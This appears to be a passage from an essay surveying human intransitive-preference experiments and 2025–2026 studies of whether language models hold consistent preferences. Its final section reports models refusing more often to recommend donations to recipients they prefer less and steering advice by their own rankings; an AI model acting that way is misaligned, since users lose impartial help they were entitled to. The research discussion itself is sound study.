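Few of these experiments measured how conflicted the participants felt. To show that conflict causes cycles, an experimenter would need to vary the conflict between a person's goals and see whether her preferences became more cyclic.

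Tversky gave 36 students his original set of gambles, a second set with larger differences in the chance of winning, and a third with smaller differences in the prizes. Thirteen students showed his circular pattern in the original set, six in the second and eight in the third. So the same two goals can produce more or fewer cycles depending on how far apart the options are. Tversky's explanation accounts for this better than the idea that conflicting goals make people inconsistent in general.

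Regenwetter and colleagues made the conflict harder to resolve by using gambles with equal average winnings, so that a better chance of winning exactly offset a smaller prize. Eight of their 18 students exceeded the triangle limit in at least one way with these gambles, compared with four for Tversky's gambles, but only one student did so by a statistically significant amount with each set. Harder trade-offs may therefore make people's choices more variable without giving them cyclic preferences.

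Psychologists have studied other conflicts more directly, especially those between what people want to do and what they think they should do. Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman found in 2008 that people more often choose what they think they should do if the choice will take effect later. This is good evidence that different motives can prevail at different times, but such a shift, like Cheever's change of mind about drinking, need not involve a cycle.

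A year earlier, Uzma Khan and Ravi Dhar had found that people may indulge themselves more when they expect to make a similar choice later, apparently because they think they will behave better next time. This is a problem for Ainslie's theory, in which linking today's choice to later ones usually strengthens self-control. He could reply that these people treated today's choice as an exception rather than a precedent.

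### Whether people lose money

None of these experiments offered people a series of trades around a cycle, so none showed anyone being money-pumped. Tversky's participants played only one of their chosen gambles for money at the end of a session. Even the largest mistake, choosing gamble a over gamble e, would have reduced their expected winnings by only 37 cents.

Tversky gave a hypothetical example from outside the laboratory, in which someone plans to buy a basic car for $2,089. The salesman offers him power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, and each seems worth the small addition to the price. He ends up with a car that costs $2,593, and then realises that he would rather have the basic model and the $504. Unlike Mr. S., who paid to return to where he started, he has the extras he paid for.

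Tversky also explained why such losses might be rare or hard to notice. People usually make choices in sequence and discard options as they go. Someone who chooses a second flat over the first, and then a third over the second, may never compare the third with the first, which somebody else may have rented by then. If she does compare them and finds that she prefers the first, she can tell herself that her tastes have changed.

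Tversky doubted that people who choose this way are necessarily irrational. Comparing options one respect at a time saves effort and usually leads to good choices. It is risky mainly when someone designs the options to exploit it, as he had done in his experiments and as the dean does with Mr. S. People may also correct a cycle once they see it. Tversky cites a 1965 study by Kenneth MacCrimmon in which business executives tended to change their choices to make them transitive after learning they had chosen in a circle.

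## Evidence on whether language models have consistent preferences

Writers on AI predicted that capable machines would have consistent preferences long before anyone could ask a machine which of two outcomes it preferred. Language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, now readily answer such questions. They are also convenient to test because a researcher can ask a model each question in a fresh session, with no record of the others, whereas a student who compares the same gambles 20 times may remember her earlier answers.

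### Noise, wording and competing goals

A model that chooses A over B, B over C and C over A may have done so by chance. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If chance alone caused the cycle, asking each question many times and taking the majority answer should remove it.

A model's choice may reflect how the question was asked rather than a preference. The model might favour whichever option comes first, or the one with more detail. Repeating the same question won't reveal this, so the researcher has to swap the order, change the labels and rephrase the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) includes a simple check in which both labels stand for the same option, so an unbiased model should give each label half of the probability.

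The values a model favours can also depend on the length of its answer. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compares the values models favour in short answers with those they favour when writing out arguments. How well the two agree depends on how many arguments the researchers ask for.

Finally, the model may have competing goals, perhaps because it learned from the writing of people who wanted different things. If one goal determines each answer, but not always the same goal, then each answer fits some consistent ranking, and the proportions of answers satisfy the triangle inequality. If the model instead combines its goals by a poor rule, as Mr. S. does, the cycle in its preferences should persist when the questions are repeated or rephrased.

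### Fitting a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a ceramic coffee mug or physicists discovering a new particle. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

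They then assumed that each outcome x has an average value μ(x), and that its value varies around this average by chance, with variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If x is worth one point more than y on average and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose x 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted choices are as close as possible to the recorded ones.

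The formula gives x a more than 50% chance of being chosen whenever x's average is higher, so the fitted values can't contain a cycle. The test is how well these values predict choices that the researchers left out of the fit.

| | Random answers | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of answers for the more popular outcome | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Correct predictions for pairs left out of the fit | 50.3% | 92.0% |

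(Random answers score above 50% in the first row because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly.)

The fit was better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The probability of a cycle among three randomly drawn outcomes fell sharply as models got larger, to below 1% for the largest. Random answers to the three pairwise comparisons would form a cycle a quarter of the time, so noise alone can't explain these results.

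However, random sets of three outcomes are a poor test for cycles. A set that contains a mug, $5,000 and a new particle is easy to rank by almost any rule. Tversky found cycles by choosing gambles that differed only slightly. Even a low rate can mean many cycles, because 500 outcomes make more than 20 million sets of three, so a rate of 0.5% would mean over 100,000 cycles.

Mazeika and colleagues took the decisiveness of larger models as a sign that their preferences were becoming complete, but a model with a preferential gap between a mug and a parrot would still have to answer "A" or "B". Finding the gap would require the usual test of slightly improving one option and checking whether the model then prefers it. Averaging over both orders of the options also hides a bias towards one answer, since a model that always answers "A" looks the same as one that is indifferent.

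The researchers also found some evidence in the models' internal activity. They could predict the fitted values from the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, a large model, almost as well as from its choices, but did little better than chance with the smallest Llama model. The large model therefore contains information about how it ranks outcomes, though this doesn't prove that it uses the information to choose.

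### Tversky's gambles again

Song and colleagues used options that were close together. They tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five sets of gambles from experiments on people, including three of Tversky's. They wrote each question in six ways, for example with the chance of winning as "7/24" or "29.17%", and collected 60,000 choices.

Each model's answers were tested against weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, separately for each set of gambles and each way of writing the question. Of the 600 tests, 11 gave substantial evidence of a violation, and ten of those 11 were tests of the triangle inequality. Seven of the 11 came from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct.

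Six of the violations occurred when the question gave the prize with a dollar sign and the chance as a percentage. The gambles were the same in every version, so wording seems to matter more here than any conflict between prizes and chances. The models could also answer with only one token, so they could not write out any reasoning first.

### Ladders of outcomes

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a harder test. The researchers took 100 of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used and asked Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, to write three worse and three better versions of each. For the outcome "A human is happy for ten minutes", the seven versions, including the original, range from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness the person has ever felt.

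When models directly compared two steps in a series of increasingly good options, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. They then compared every step with each of 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving an alligator from death. As the steps improve, a consistent model should choose them over a given alternative at least as often as before. This held across the whole series in only 59.5% of cases.

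To see how a fall can imply a cycle, suppose a model chooses step 3 over the alligator 70% of the time but step 4 over the alligator only 40% of the time. By majority, it prefers step 3 to the alligator and the alligator to step 4. It also prefers step 4 to step 3 when it compares them directly, and so

step 4 ≻ step 3 ≻ alligator ≻ step 4.

A fall is a cycle of this kind only when the percentage crosses 50%, though the slides that accompany *Incoherent Values?* treat every fall as one. If the percentage falls from 90% to 80%, the model still prefers both steps to the alligator, and its majority choices form a consistent ranking. The 59.5% figure counts falls of every size.

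Even a small fall in how often the model chooses the step over the alligator, from step 3 to step 4, is hard to explain by goals that take turns if the fall is too reliable to be chance. Any consistent ranking that puts step 4 above step 3, and step 3 above the alligator, also puts step 4 above the alligator. If every goal favours the higher step, then step 4 must beat the alligator at least as often as step 3 does, however often each goal is in control. If the model chooses step 4 over step 3 only 97% of the time, the triangle inequality allows a fall of at most three percentage points. A larger fall must come from something else, such as wording, a rule that produces real cycles, or a change in which goals are in control from one question to another.

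To limit chance, the researchers set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they pick words, to 0. But this can make small differences look large. If the probability a model assigns to an answer drops from 51% on one question to 49% on the next, then at temperature 0 the model will go from always giving that answer to never giving it.

When GLM-4.5 Hybrid, a model from Z.ai, compared human happiness with the alligator, it chose happiness less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7 than at step 6. Wording may explain the first fall. Step 3 describes a milder happiness in 22 words, while step 4 is the original seven-word sentence, so the model may have been responding to the extra detail in step 3. The second fall is harder to explain this way, because both descriptions are long.

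The models differed greatly in how often their choices never fell:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | Not tested |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

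Five of the six models tested with and without written reasoning did better when they reasoned before answering. Model size mattered less than Mazeika and colleagues had found. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much less capable model, did slightly better than GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

A high score doesn't always mean that a model responds sensibly to the steps. A model that always saved the alligator, however happy the human would be, would get a perfect score. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose choices changed little from step to step. With reasoning on, only 58% of its ladder comparisons showed a reliable upward trend, the lowest figure for any model. (Someone who always puts saving lives first would show the same pattern, so it isn't necessarily a fault.)

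*Incoherent Values?* also argues that noise can't be the main cause of the falls, because they are concentrated in certain topics. With reasoning on, models had no falls 89% of the time for life and species, but only 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. But there was only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species, so a few badly written steps could account for the difference.

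### Base models as mixtures of personas

GLM-4.5 Base had the lowest score. It is a base model, meaning its developers have not yet trained it to act as an assistant. It has learned to continue any kind of text, so it might answer one question as a farmer would and the next as a conservationist would. The slides for *Incoherent Values?* call its result "strong support" for the view that base models are mixtures of many possible personas, and that later training selects among them.

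The view is plausible, but this result doesn't support it strongly. If each persona has a consistent ranking and prefers the higher steps, a fixed mixture of personas can't produce a fall, just as goals that take turns can't. The personas might disagree about the order of the steps, but the researchers did not measure how well the base model orders them. Each question might instead bring out different personas, but then the explanation involves sensitivity to wording as well as competing goals.

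The low score may also be partly an effect of measurement. The researchers scored the base model by the probabilities it gave to each answer instead of by counting answers, so even tiny dips could count as falls. Its choices followed the ladders quite well overall, with a reliable upward trend in 87.4% of comparisons. (An appendix describes its trend as running in the wrong direction, but this conflicts with the test for an upward trend.)

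Song and colleagues' results fit the persona view better. All 11 violations came from models Meta had trained to chat or follow instructions, and a mixture of consistent rankings always described the base models' choices best.

But a model that answered at random would also fit such a mixture. If it chose each gamble in a pair half the time, the total in the triangle inequality would be ½ + ½ − ½ = ½, below the limit of 1. A model that always named the first gamble would fit too, because the researchers combined the answers from both orders. When they let a base model write freely, it produced a list that included "I choose Gamble 1", "I choose Gamble 2" and "I choose neither", so it may hardly have been choosing at all.

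### Several rankings in one model

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) directly tested whether a model's answers come from several rankings. They asked seven models, including Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, to compare pairs of options from four sets of 50. The models had to say which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should kill, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life.

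The first test was whether a single ranking with random noise could explain the answers. If the noise is independent and equally strong for every option, the choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. On almost every task, almost all the models violated this condition more than such noise could explain.

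The experiment used four wordings, both option orders and random labels. Significant violations remained in every case when each wording and order was analysed separately. The phrasing of the question and the order of the options therefore can't fully explain the violations, though the descriptions of the options might still matter.

A model can violate strong stochastic transitivity without having cyclic preferences. Suppose it always values a mug slightly above a pencil, while the value it gives a mystery parcel varies widely around an average just above the mug's. It will choose the mug over the pencil nearly every time, but the parcel over either of them only slightly more than half the time. These choices violate the condition, although the average values give a consistent ranking. The method in *Utility Engineering* allows for such cases because it gives each outcome its own variance.

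Some violations were more serious. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking is consistent with all three majority choices.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of up to five rankings, with some noise. To check that the extra rankings weren't fitting chance patterns in the data, they used the model to predict choices on pairs left out of the fitting. The mixture of rankings did at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains for the moral dilemmas and half-lives. They also estimated an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking produces all the answers and 2 if two rankings each produce half.

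| Source of answers | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| People | 2.6 | | |

The human answers to the moral dilemmas came from many different people. One ranking, which protected children and pregnant women, accounted for 59% of the answers, and another, which protected doctors and executives, accounted for 26%. Gemma 4 had a single ranking, which resembled the first. But it had about three rankings for jokes, so a model can have a single ranking on one subject and several on another.

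The city population results suggest that not every ranking reflects a goal. Denver, which is actually the 19th largest city in the United States, was third of the 50 cities in two of DeepSeek-R1's rankings and 41st in its most common one. Presumably no goal about Denver's size explains the difference. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, but say that the rankings for moral questions reflect different systems of value. The statistics alone can't establish that distinction, because the same pattern appears in both cases.

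The paper also acknowledges that its method can't distinguish several rankings from noise that affects related options together, and that it has no independent evidence for the rankings it infers. In trials with artificial data, the method worked well for up to four rankings but less well for five, so the figure of 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 is uncertain. As with the pooling theorems, a model that can be described as a mixture doesn't necessarily have real parts.

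A version of Birnbaum's method might provide better evidence. It would compare a model's answers within each conversation to distinguish lasting personas from random variation. However, later answers may agree with earlier ones only because the earlier ones are in the model's context.

### Axioms, bets and errors

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on the four axioms of expected utility. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often. The researchers then tried to induce emotions in Qwen3, a small model from Alibaba, either by telling it to act like someone feeling a given emotion or by altering its internal activity. Both methods made it somewhat less consistent, and the effect grew when the researchers applied them more strongly.

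The emotions changed the preferences of Qwen3 with reasoning more than they changed its consistency. Normally, the model took a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's average winnings exceeded the sum it could have for certain. When told to be afraid, it hardly ever gambled. An observer who combined answers from calm and frightened sessions might find a cycle even if the answers within each session were consistent.

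Tests that use gambles for money are less informative about competing goals. Multiplying each prize by its probability gives a complete ranking of the gambles, so a model that can do this calculation has no conflict to resolve. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always match its answer. When asked to choose between $20 and $30, a Qwen3 model wrote a long passage that ended with the decision to answer "Indifferent", but then answered "B", the $30.

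*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports a test based on Dutch books. The test resembles a money pump but concerns models' beliefs. Suppose a model gives a statement a 70% chance of being true and a 50% chance of being false. If it bets accordingly, it will pay $1.20 for two bets, exactly one of which pays $1.

The researchers questioned four small models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. When the questions had the same format, inconsistency was negligible by a standard the researchers had set in advance. But the probabilities that the models gave to a statement and its negation often failed to add up to 100%, especially in the smallest model. This problem didn't show up in the averages, because a model that gives the same confident answer to everything passes several of the other tests.

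*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) is about a different kind of inconsistency. It asks whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving unpredictably, and how this changes as models become more capable and tasks more complex. It divides error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its squared error is 4. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half is right on average, but its variance is 4, so its mean squared error is also 4. The paper defines incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, which is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second. In an artificial setting, this share approached 100% as models grew larger.

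That is a reason not to assume that larger systems will always fail more consistently, but it is little evidence about cyclic preferences. An agent that always chose A over B, B over C and C over A would have cyclic preferences but no variance. High variance also can't distinguish noise from competing goals, because two sub-agents that took turns, one always answering 8 and the other 12, would look just like the second model.

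### From answers to behaviour

A model's choices between written outcomes matter more if they predict what it will do. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured the preferences of five leading models in two ways and found that the results agreed closely. All five models gave donation advice that matched their preferences without being told to act on them. They also refused more often to recommend donations to recipients they preferred less.

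The preferences had much less effect on how well the models performed. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two models were slightly more accurate when a recipient they preferred would benefit, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear difference. On longer tasks that required a series of actions, the researchers found no effect.

Experiments with writing tasks support the same conclusion. Researchers told models that a good essay would bring about a particular outcome. The essays were no better when the models had ranked that outcome highly than when they had ranked it low. Telling the models to try harder did improve their essays, so they were capable of better work. They may not have believed that the outcome depended on the essay. But if a model's preferences affect its advice and not its effort, even a perfectly consistent ranking gives little reason to expect the model to make plans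 to bring about what it ranks highest.
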